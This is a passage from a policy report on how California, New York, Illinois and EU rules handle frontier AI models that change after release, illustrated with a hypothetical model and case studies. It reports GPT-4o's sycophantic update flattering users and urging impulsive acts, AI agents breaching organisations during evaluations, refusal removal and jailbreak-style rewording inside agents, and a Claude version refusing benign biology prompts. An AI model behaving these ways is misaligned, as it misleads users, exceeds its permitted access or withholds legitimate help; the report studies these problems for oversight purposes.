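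Federal law could displace some of these duties. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports, for which a developer may follow a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent. The Illinois provision refers to compliance with the whole act, so it could in principle extend to the release report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits. President Trump's June 2026 executive order seems unlikely to qualify because the review of new frontier models it created is voluntary.

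Nobody can enforce the New York or Illinois act until 2027. On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce her state's act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

California's Attorney General has been able to sue since January 2026. The July guide describes the penalties and mentions no lawsuit, but this is weak evidence that none has been filed, because a compliance checklist might well leave one out. Outside groups can accuse a company of a breach but can't sue for these penalties themselves. From 2027, the state must publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents and whistleblowers' disclosures. The reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they won't identify the companies involved.

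### Alder under California's law

Alder's invented developer counts as large, so it must already have a published framework on day 0.

| Day | Event | Duty under SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start using Alder every day | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment, sent to the state | Confidential |
| 60 | Forty outside organisations get access | Transparency report, unless access is mainly for development or evaluation | Arguable |
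| 90 | Release to everyone | Transparency report | Public |
| 120 | Unannounced post-training update | New report if the change is substantial | Arguable |
| 150 | Tool for operating computers | New report if adding a tool substantially modifies the model | Arguable, but less likely |
| 200 | Four times the computing per answer | Probably none | None, unless the company's framework counts it |

Daily use by staff on day 0 probably counts as extensive, so the company should carry out whatever review its framework promises. The confidential summary could come much later. If the company had sent its last one the day before, the next would be due around day 90, about when the model is released to the public. A company with a six-month schedule that it could defend as reasonable might not tell the state about internal use of Alder until after the public release.

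If the forty organisations mainly test Alder, the company owes no report on day 60. If even one of them got access mainly to use Alder in its own business, the company deployed the model on day 60, and the system card on day 90 was thirty days late.

The silent update on day 120 is the hardest of the later changes to judge. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are modifications on any reading, since the act names them in its compute count, so the only doubt is whether the update was substantial. If it was, the company broke the law by not disclosing it. A company whose rule depended on changes in dangerous abilities would have to test the updated model to find out, but the act requires that test only if the company's framework does.

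There are arguments both ways about whether the tool on day 150 requires a new report. The act defines an AI model broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a system that can operate a computer produces a new kind of output. But the modifications the act names are forms of training, and the tool does not change the weights. If the company decides that no new report is due, the day 90 report may no longer describe Alder's outputs and intended uses accurately, and the act contains no separate duty to correct it.

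The case for a report is weakest on day 200, because the weights and tools stay the same and the definition of a frontier model does not depend on computing at the time of use. Even so, the extra computing may raise Alder's abilities more than the update on day 120 did. The company could add a rule for such changes to its framework, and would then have to follow it.

Under New York's act, the answers on the release report would be the same for all six events, but the company would also need a disclosure statement on file before developing or using Alder in the state. In Illinois, giving organisations access on day 60 mainly so they could research Alder would not trigger a report. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could also ask the company why it published nothing on day 120.

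## What the European Union requires at release and afterwards

The European Union's AI Act also starts a set of duties when a company first offers a model to outsiders. Those duties last as long as the model does, so the Act depends less than the state laws do on deciding whether a change counts as a new release. The strictest duties cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so Alder easily qualifies.

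Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

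### Placing on the market

The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as offering a model through an API, making it available for download, copying it onto a customer's own machines and putting it in a phone app. The rule applies wherever the provider is based. If a developer supplies a model to a company outside the Union, and that company builds it into a product it sells in the Union, the Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market. The developer is then the provider, unless it has clearly ruled out use in the Union, in which case the product's maker is the provider.

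Article 2(8) is the Act's closest equivalent to California's exemption for development and evaluation. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A laboratory that tests a model for its developer easily qualifies, but a customer that uses the model in its own business probably doesn't.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

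### The provider's own changes and other people's

A model can have only one first supply, so it matters what counts as the same model. The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. A provider that retrains its model after release has therefore not placed a new one on the market, but it must keep assessing the model's risks and keep its documentation current.

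The broad view also affects the grace period. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission extends this period to such a model's whole life cycle. On that reading, a company that has spent 2026 post-training a model from early 2025 can wait until that deadline, while a company that pre-trained a new model must comply at once. Because much recent progress has come from post-training, the older model could be the more capable one.

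A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and the guidelines ask providers to estimate the total before pre-training begins. The Commission may therefore know about a model months before its release, but at that stage it learns little more than how much computing the provider expects to use and how the provider arrived at the estimate.

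When another company modifies a model, the Commission regards that company as the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. In this example, a modifier who doesn't know the original figure would become a provider after using about a sixth as much compute as one who does.

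The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. It reasons that the original provider cannot be expected to foresee the effects of such a large change, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This puts a heavy burden on the provider, because someone can remove a model's refusals with very little compute.

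### The Code of Practice before release

The Act states its duties for these models in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that have not signed must show another way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

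The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Signatories first write a safety framework, which they must approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter tests, which may be automated, throughout the model's life cycle. They choose the trigger points and must justify the choice in the framework. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to run the model, or the tools and permissions it has. A signatory could test after every fourfold rise in compute, as Anthropic once promised, or whenever another thousand employees get access. If a light test turns up something worrying, the signatory must investigate further or carry out a full assessment.

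A full assessment is compulsory before the model goes on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

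The tests have to be much more rigorous than the light tests. Testers should try to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it and giving it tools, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified.

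Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, supplying or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. None of the three state laws has such a rule, though New York dropped a similar one. But the signatory writes the criteria for what is acceptable, and the release does not need the AI Office's approval.

The results go into the Model Report, where the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The report also includes test results with samples of the model's output, the system prompt, how the company has used the model internally, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. This is far more than California requires in a transparency report, but the public sees less of it. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic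 risk.

The AI Office should receive the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.7 allows a signatory to send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith and gets an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead with the release and anything that materially changes the wider risk landscape, but need not include the test results. The public may therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the regulator sees its full test results.

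### Changes after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market. They might do this by collecting user complaints, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums for signs of misuse, or analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, any written reasoning steps it produces, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This lets evaluators find problems the signatory missed. Signatories cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases.

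Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case that the risks are acceptable. One example is a material change in what a model can do or tends to do, caused by "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". These are the three kinds of change that Alder undergoes after day 90. Other examples are a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. The measure covers far more than a California court could confidently read into "substantially modified".

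A signatory that deliberately changes the model has to finish a new full assessment and update the report before the changed version reaches the market. If it discovers that something else, such as a new technique for getting round safeguards, has undermined its case, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report, with no set number of days. In either case, it has to send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, and the 15-day extension is also available.

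A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances (its tools and other means of acting) have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

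The exception that spares unchanged models from six-monthly reporting does not contain the word "materially". A company that judges an update too small to report when it ships must therefore still include it in the next six-monthly report if it changed the model's abilities at all. This is probably the Code's best protection against silent updates, although it informs only the regulator, not users. The duty ends once the company's newer models have overtaken this one, even if millions of people still use it.

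An initial report of an incident is due within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if it causes a death and fifteen if it seriously harms health, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California's law requires a report only once the theft has led to death or injury.

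### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 of the Code spares companies from repeating expensive work on a model that is no more dangerous than an existing one. For each risk, the signatory compares the new model with a "safe reference model". The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, though the signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

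A model that passes does not need outside evaluators before release, and its provider does not have to give them free access afterwards. The provider can also skip the six-monthly updates if the model passes for every identified risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

This is sensible for a small, cheap version of a large model that the company has already assessed, but it has two weaknesses. First, any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable, even though nobody assessed it under the Code. Second, small gains in capability could add up, as each new model is a little more capable than the last and becomes the reference for the next. The appendix tells signatories to leave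 a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but it does not require them to compare new models with the original reference.

### High-risk systems

The Act treats changes differently for products built for a particular sensitive use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before it goes on sale, such a "high-risk system" must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. If the provider later makes a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

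Under Article 43(4), when a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The maker of a hiring tool could state from the start that it will retrain the tool every month on recent applications, within fixed limits on error rates, and then do so without a new assessment. Medical device regulators use a similar arrangement. Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects data, partly from the organisations that use the product, on how it performs throughout its life.

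The definition of a substantial modification gives providers of high-risk systems more guidance than providers of general-purpose models get, because it refers to written requirements and a stated purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If the hiring tool runs on Alder, an update to Alder's weights could change how the tool ranks people, and the tool's maker would have to judge whether it still conforms. The Act requires Alder's provider to keep its documentation for such companies up to date, but this does little to help the tool's maker if the update arrives before the revised documentation.

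The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### Whether internal use alone is enough

It is unclear whether a company that uses a model only internally has duties under the Act, which, unlike California's law, does not explicitly mention internal use. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market, so one that never sells its model might never become a provider.

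Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the most detailed case that internal use does count. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, finds four ways to read the Act's scope so that it covers systems a company runs for itself:

- the company "puts into service" a system for its own use in the Union
- it supplies the system on the Union market for use in a business, which may be its own
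- it is a "deployer", because it or its staff use the system in the Union
- staff in the Union use the output of a system that runs elsewhere

All four concern AI systems, meaning finished tools, while the duties discussed here concern models. This is the hardest part of the argument, because the Act refers to placing models on the market but never to putting them into service, so an opponent can argue that internal use of a model triggers nothing. Apollo relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which says a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Apollo argues that staff rarely use a bare model, because useful work requires an interface, tools and permissions, and those turn it into a system.

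Two other objections rely on exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo reads "solely" strictly and distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, so a model that helps build the next commercial model would not qualify. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service, which Apollo takes to mean work done before internal use starts.

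Apollo's reading is plausible, but part of Recital 97 in the preamble supports the opposite view. It excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The recital then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports Apollo's reading for the models at issue. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create duties of its own.

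Under the Commission's guidelines, a model can count as placed on the market even if a company uses it only internally. One of their examples is a model that the company needs in order to serve its customers, or whose internal use affects the rights of people in the Union. A model used internally to answer customer complaints would be covered, and one that writes much of the code for a company's commercial chatbot arguably would be too. It is less clear whether the example covers a model that only helps researchers design its successor.

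The dispute matters less when a company intends to sell the model, because the life cycle starts with pre-training and the Code's safety chapter covers stages before release. The chapter's definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the assessment of the model on sale also covers a "helpful-only" version that staff use. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own use only has the strongest reason to argue that the Act does not apply, and no court has yet decided whether it does.

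### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways*, works at a firm that represents model providers in the Union. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after they go on the market, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

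The safety questions became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called on providers to get "their advanced models under control" and noted that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

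By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. These questions show its interest in testing well before release, but they do not settle whether the Act covers internal use. Reports up to early December mention questions and warnings, but no fine or recall under these rules.

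The tech commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, seems to regard release as the point at which to stop a dangerous model. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she argued that a company that describes its system as very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also warned that competition could push companies to sell products they had not tested enough.

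The AI Office still depends heavily on what providers choose to tell it. Three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained about this in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about matters such as compute and test results. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for insiders and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints form excludes the duties of model providers, so ordinary users cannot use it to report a suspected silent update.

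### Alder under the Code

Suppose that Alder is its developer's most capable model, that the developer has signed the Code, and that some of the developer's staff and some of the forty outside organisations are in the Union.

| Day | Event | Duty under the Code | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Company plans the training run | Notify the Commission; approve a framework within four weeks | The 10^25 threshold |
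| 0 | Staff start using Alder every day | Light tests, if a trigger point falls here | The company's framework |
| 60 | Forty outside organisations get access | Full assessment and Model Report, if this is commercial supply | The terms of access |
| 90 | Release to everyone | The same, if day 60 did not count; otherwise perhaps an update | The company, on whether use changes materially |
| 120 | Unannounced post-training update | New full assessment before the update ships, if material | The company |
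| 150 | Tool for operating computers | Same | The company |
| 200 | Four times the computing per answer | Same | The company |

The Code covers the first sixty days more directly than California's law does. The Model Report must describe how the company has used Alder internally, and the company may use it only if it has found the risks acceptable. But the AI Office receives that description only when the model goes on the market, so it learns about the internal use afterwards unless it asks earlier.

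Alder's release date under EU law is probably day 60, because one organisation in the Union using it for its own business is enough to place it on the market, even free of charge. In that case, the company would need an approved framework by day 46 and a finished assessment by day 60. General release on day 90 would not be a second placing on the market. It would require an updated report only if opening Alder to everyone undermined the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable. A careful company would have planned for general release in the first report.

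What the company must do after day 90 depends on whether its post-training update is "material", a term the Code's glossary does not define. If the company considers the update material, it must finish a full assessment before day 120. Four weeks of testing would have to start around day 92, just after the general release, although the company can reuse earlier results that are still valid. If it considers the update immaterial, it can ship the new version immediately. The delay gives the company a strong commercial reason to consider the update immaterial.

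The company's own Model Report limits that freedom. It has to list the conditions under which the case for safety would fail, and if one of them comes true, that is an example of a reason to update the report. If the report on day 60 assumed that Alder could only write text, the computer-operating tool on day 150 makes that assumption false. The same tool might change nothing if the report allowed for tools and included a large safety margin. A company can therefore reduce its later duties by assessing more at the start, or by writing vaguer conditions. The AI Office can dispute the result, because the Code's standard is "reasonable grounds", not just the company's opinion, but only if it knows that something changed.

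It should know by about day 240, when the six-monthly report is due if the company sent the first one on day 60. That report would have to include any of the three changes that altered Alder's abilities or tools, whatever the company thought of them at the time. By then users would have had the updated weights for four months. The company could skip the report on Alder if it planned to place a more capable model on the market by day 260.

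## How models change after release

A developer deciding whether an update is substantial or material must first guess how much it changes the model, and that guess can be badly wrong. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists new training, new system prompts and quantisation (rounding the weights so that the model takes up less memory) among the changes to a deployed model.

### Further post-training: GPT-4o in April 2025

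OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

The update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT to the score that guides reinforcement learning. That score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself,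 but the combined model was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers did report that the model felt slightly off. Managers weighed those impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

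OpenAI staff spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) relays a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that free users got the old version back first and paying users would get it later on 29 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

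OpenAI then changed its process. Behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. The company added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

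If OpenAI had applied a legal test of substantial change that April, it would probably have decided that this update did not qualify. A compulsory retest might not have caught the fault, since the launch tests did not measure it. OpenAI found the fault by watching how people used the model, within about three days of starting the rollout.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Researchers had warned of such changes two years earlier. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven tasks, including maths problems, sensitive questions, computer code and medical exams. Both models got much worse at some tasks and better at others. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a news summary, GPT-4 gave helpful answers to 5% of the sensitive questions in June, down from March, while GPT-3.5's share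 rose from 2% to 8%. It also reports that both models' code ran less often in June and that both did slightly better on visual puzzles.

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on AI Snake Oil, that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. A model may have an ability but not show it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that chatbots get their capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while later fine-tuning heavily affects their behaviour.

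*The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (TechTalks, 2023) explains that all 500 problems in the maths test asked whether a number was prime, and that every number was. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the score collapsed although neither version was working out the answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. They concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users now needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. James Zou, who co-wrote the study that reported the decline, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

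The objection defeats the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but it matters less for safety duties. Safety tests often measure behaviour directly, for example by counting how many dangerous requests a model refuses, so a change in behaviour can make the results out of date even if the underlying ability is the same. The division between pre-training and fine-tuning is also less clear than it was in 2023, because a growing share of new capability comes from post-training. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, thought the missing release notes might matter more, because nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed without documentation.

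### Safety results from one version to the next

Later studies have tested successive versions of a model on the same safety questions. They compare named releases, which a release trigger already covers, but they show how much post-training can change a safety result.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports the largest of these studies. Twenty-six professional testers at Appen wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, half of them text only and half with images. The team gave the prompts to four models and later to their successors, and people rated each answer for harm without knowing which model had produced it. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4% of the text prompts and 7% of those with images, while GPT-5 did so for 26% and 27%. Claude's rate rose from under 3% to about 20%. Mistral's Pixtral models improved but remained the worst.

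The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's summary does not match its figures for each version. For example, the summary reports a small fall in GPT's harmful answers to text prompts, but the rates for each version show a sixfold rise. In both sets of figures, the newer GPT and Claude models did worse overall. The newer versions also refused outright less often, which probably explains part of the rise.

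Updates can also make a model refuse too much. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 prompts about biological research, with each prompt tried five times. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and showed no improvement in detecting harmful requests. Counting every extra refusal as a safety improvement would therefore have been a mistake.

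### Tools and surrounding software

Adding a tool or software layer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) placed each of four recent GPT models inside five science agents, which are programs that give a model instructions, scientific tools and several steps to solve a problem. They gave each model the same 50 harmful chemistry requests with and without the agent, trying each request three times.

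When the researchers asked directly, GPT-5.2 without an agent gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests. The rate rose to 20%, 24% and 72% inside three of the five agents, and changed by 2 points or less inside the other two. The newest model in the study, GPT-6-Luna, did no worse on direct requests inside any of the agents. But when software kept rewording the requests in response to its earlier answers, its rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%, depending on the agent. AI models judged the answers, no chemist checked them, and the researchers could not tell which part of an agent's software caused the change. Even so, a developer that had tested GPT-5.2 alone would have known little about how it would behave inside the worst of these agents.

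Running a model inside an agent can also raise its ability. On 50 hard science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 68% in one agent and 70% in another. Those gains are only three and four questions, so they could be chance, but tools are usually meant to produce such gains without more training.

One way to measure the value of an improvement that takes little compute is to ask how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Suppose Alder took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a new tool raises its score on some test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Reaching that score through training alone would take 10^27 operations. The tool adds nothing to the operation count that determines whether a model is a frontier model, so a developer that scheduled its tests by training compute alone would see no reason to run one.

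### Computing power per answer

Developers can also change how long a model reasons before it replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company chooses a default trade-off between the computing used for a reply and the quality of the answer. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default to medium effort in March 2026, although its internal tests had shown slightly worse results at that level. It told users about the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on medium, which suggests that the default decides what most users get. When Anthropic reversed the change in April, it set its newest model, Opus 4.7, to a higher level than the old default.

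This evidence is about code quality, and Anthropic did not report whether dangerous abilities rose or fell with effort. It would be surprising if effort had no effect on them, since more reasoning generally helps with hard problems.

### System prompts and safeguards

The system prompt is probably the easiest part of a product to change. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured its effect in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* by giving 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The prompts ranged from instructions to answer whenever possible to instructions to refuse anything that might enable harm.

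They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refuses any request. The calculation uses the share of unsafe requests the model refuses (H) and the share of safe requests it wrongly refuses (FA). The function z converts each share into a distance from the centre of the bell curve. The measure d′ = z(H) − z(FA) rises as the model gets better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)] falls as the model refuses more readily.

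System prompts had a much larger and more consistent effect on c, a model's threshold for refusing, than on d′, its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The average c was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower under the second kind in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the averages in the study, this drop in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A refusal rate in a system card therefore describes the model under one system prompt. The results are more reliable for the ten open models, which received 850 requests under each prompt, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received only 28 to 30.

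Companies sometimes change system prompts by accident or fail to prevent unauthorized changes. In 2025, three modified prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on employees acting without permission and the third on a bad update.

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately made a change to the Claude Code prompt that looked trivial. It told the model to use at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After users complained, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for two versions of the model. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt.

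### Versions served by hosting companies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. They often alter it to save money or add features. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from commercial services with answers from Meta's published weights for four Llama models. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services they tested gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's version.

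In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints run by ten companies for changes over time. An endpoint is an address where software can call a particular model from a particular company. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next, and some services report the highest of these probabilities. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the team counted a change only if the average shifted far more than it normally did at that endpoint.

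The team found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four affected models with published weights, but companies that mainly host such models ran most of the endpoints in the sample. The 19 endpoints at OpenAI showed no change, and the 14 at xAI showed one. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

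Nobody has confirmed these changes, and the method can't distinguish a new version of a model from a change in the hardware or software running it. One of the 37 was probably a superficial relabelling of word fragments. The study is therefore good evidence that services change without explanation, but much weaker evidence that they become less safe. The method costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint, so a regulator could afford to run it continuously and look more closely when it detected a change. However, it works only where a service reveals its probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, 23% of the endpoints that responded did so.

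Other comparisons also find that a model's name is a poor guide to what a customer gets. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that hosts of the same open model differ in which variant they run, how much text it accepts and how fast it runs. According to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), quality also varies by task and changes over time. Some resellers may not supply the promised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes tests of three unofficial services. Answers from the "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" sold by one of them differed statistically from those of OpenAI's models on two sets of questions.

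Developers that host their own models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes several overlapping faults. One at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts, and a routine change in traffic distribution raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect what users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The first fault began on 5 August 2025, and the last repair reached Amazon's service on 18 September.

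### Small changes that add up

Many of these changes are small, and a developer could reasonably judge each one immaterial. But a rule applied to one update at a time can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose Alder's developer has a 100-point test of how much the model helps with a dangerous task, such as a cyberattack. Alder scored 40 in its full assessment before release. The developer treats an update as material, and does a new full assessment, only if that update raises the score by at least 10 points. It then ships six updates that each add 3 points, so the score reaches 58 without a new full assessment.

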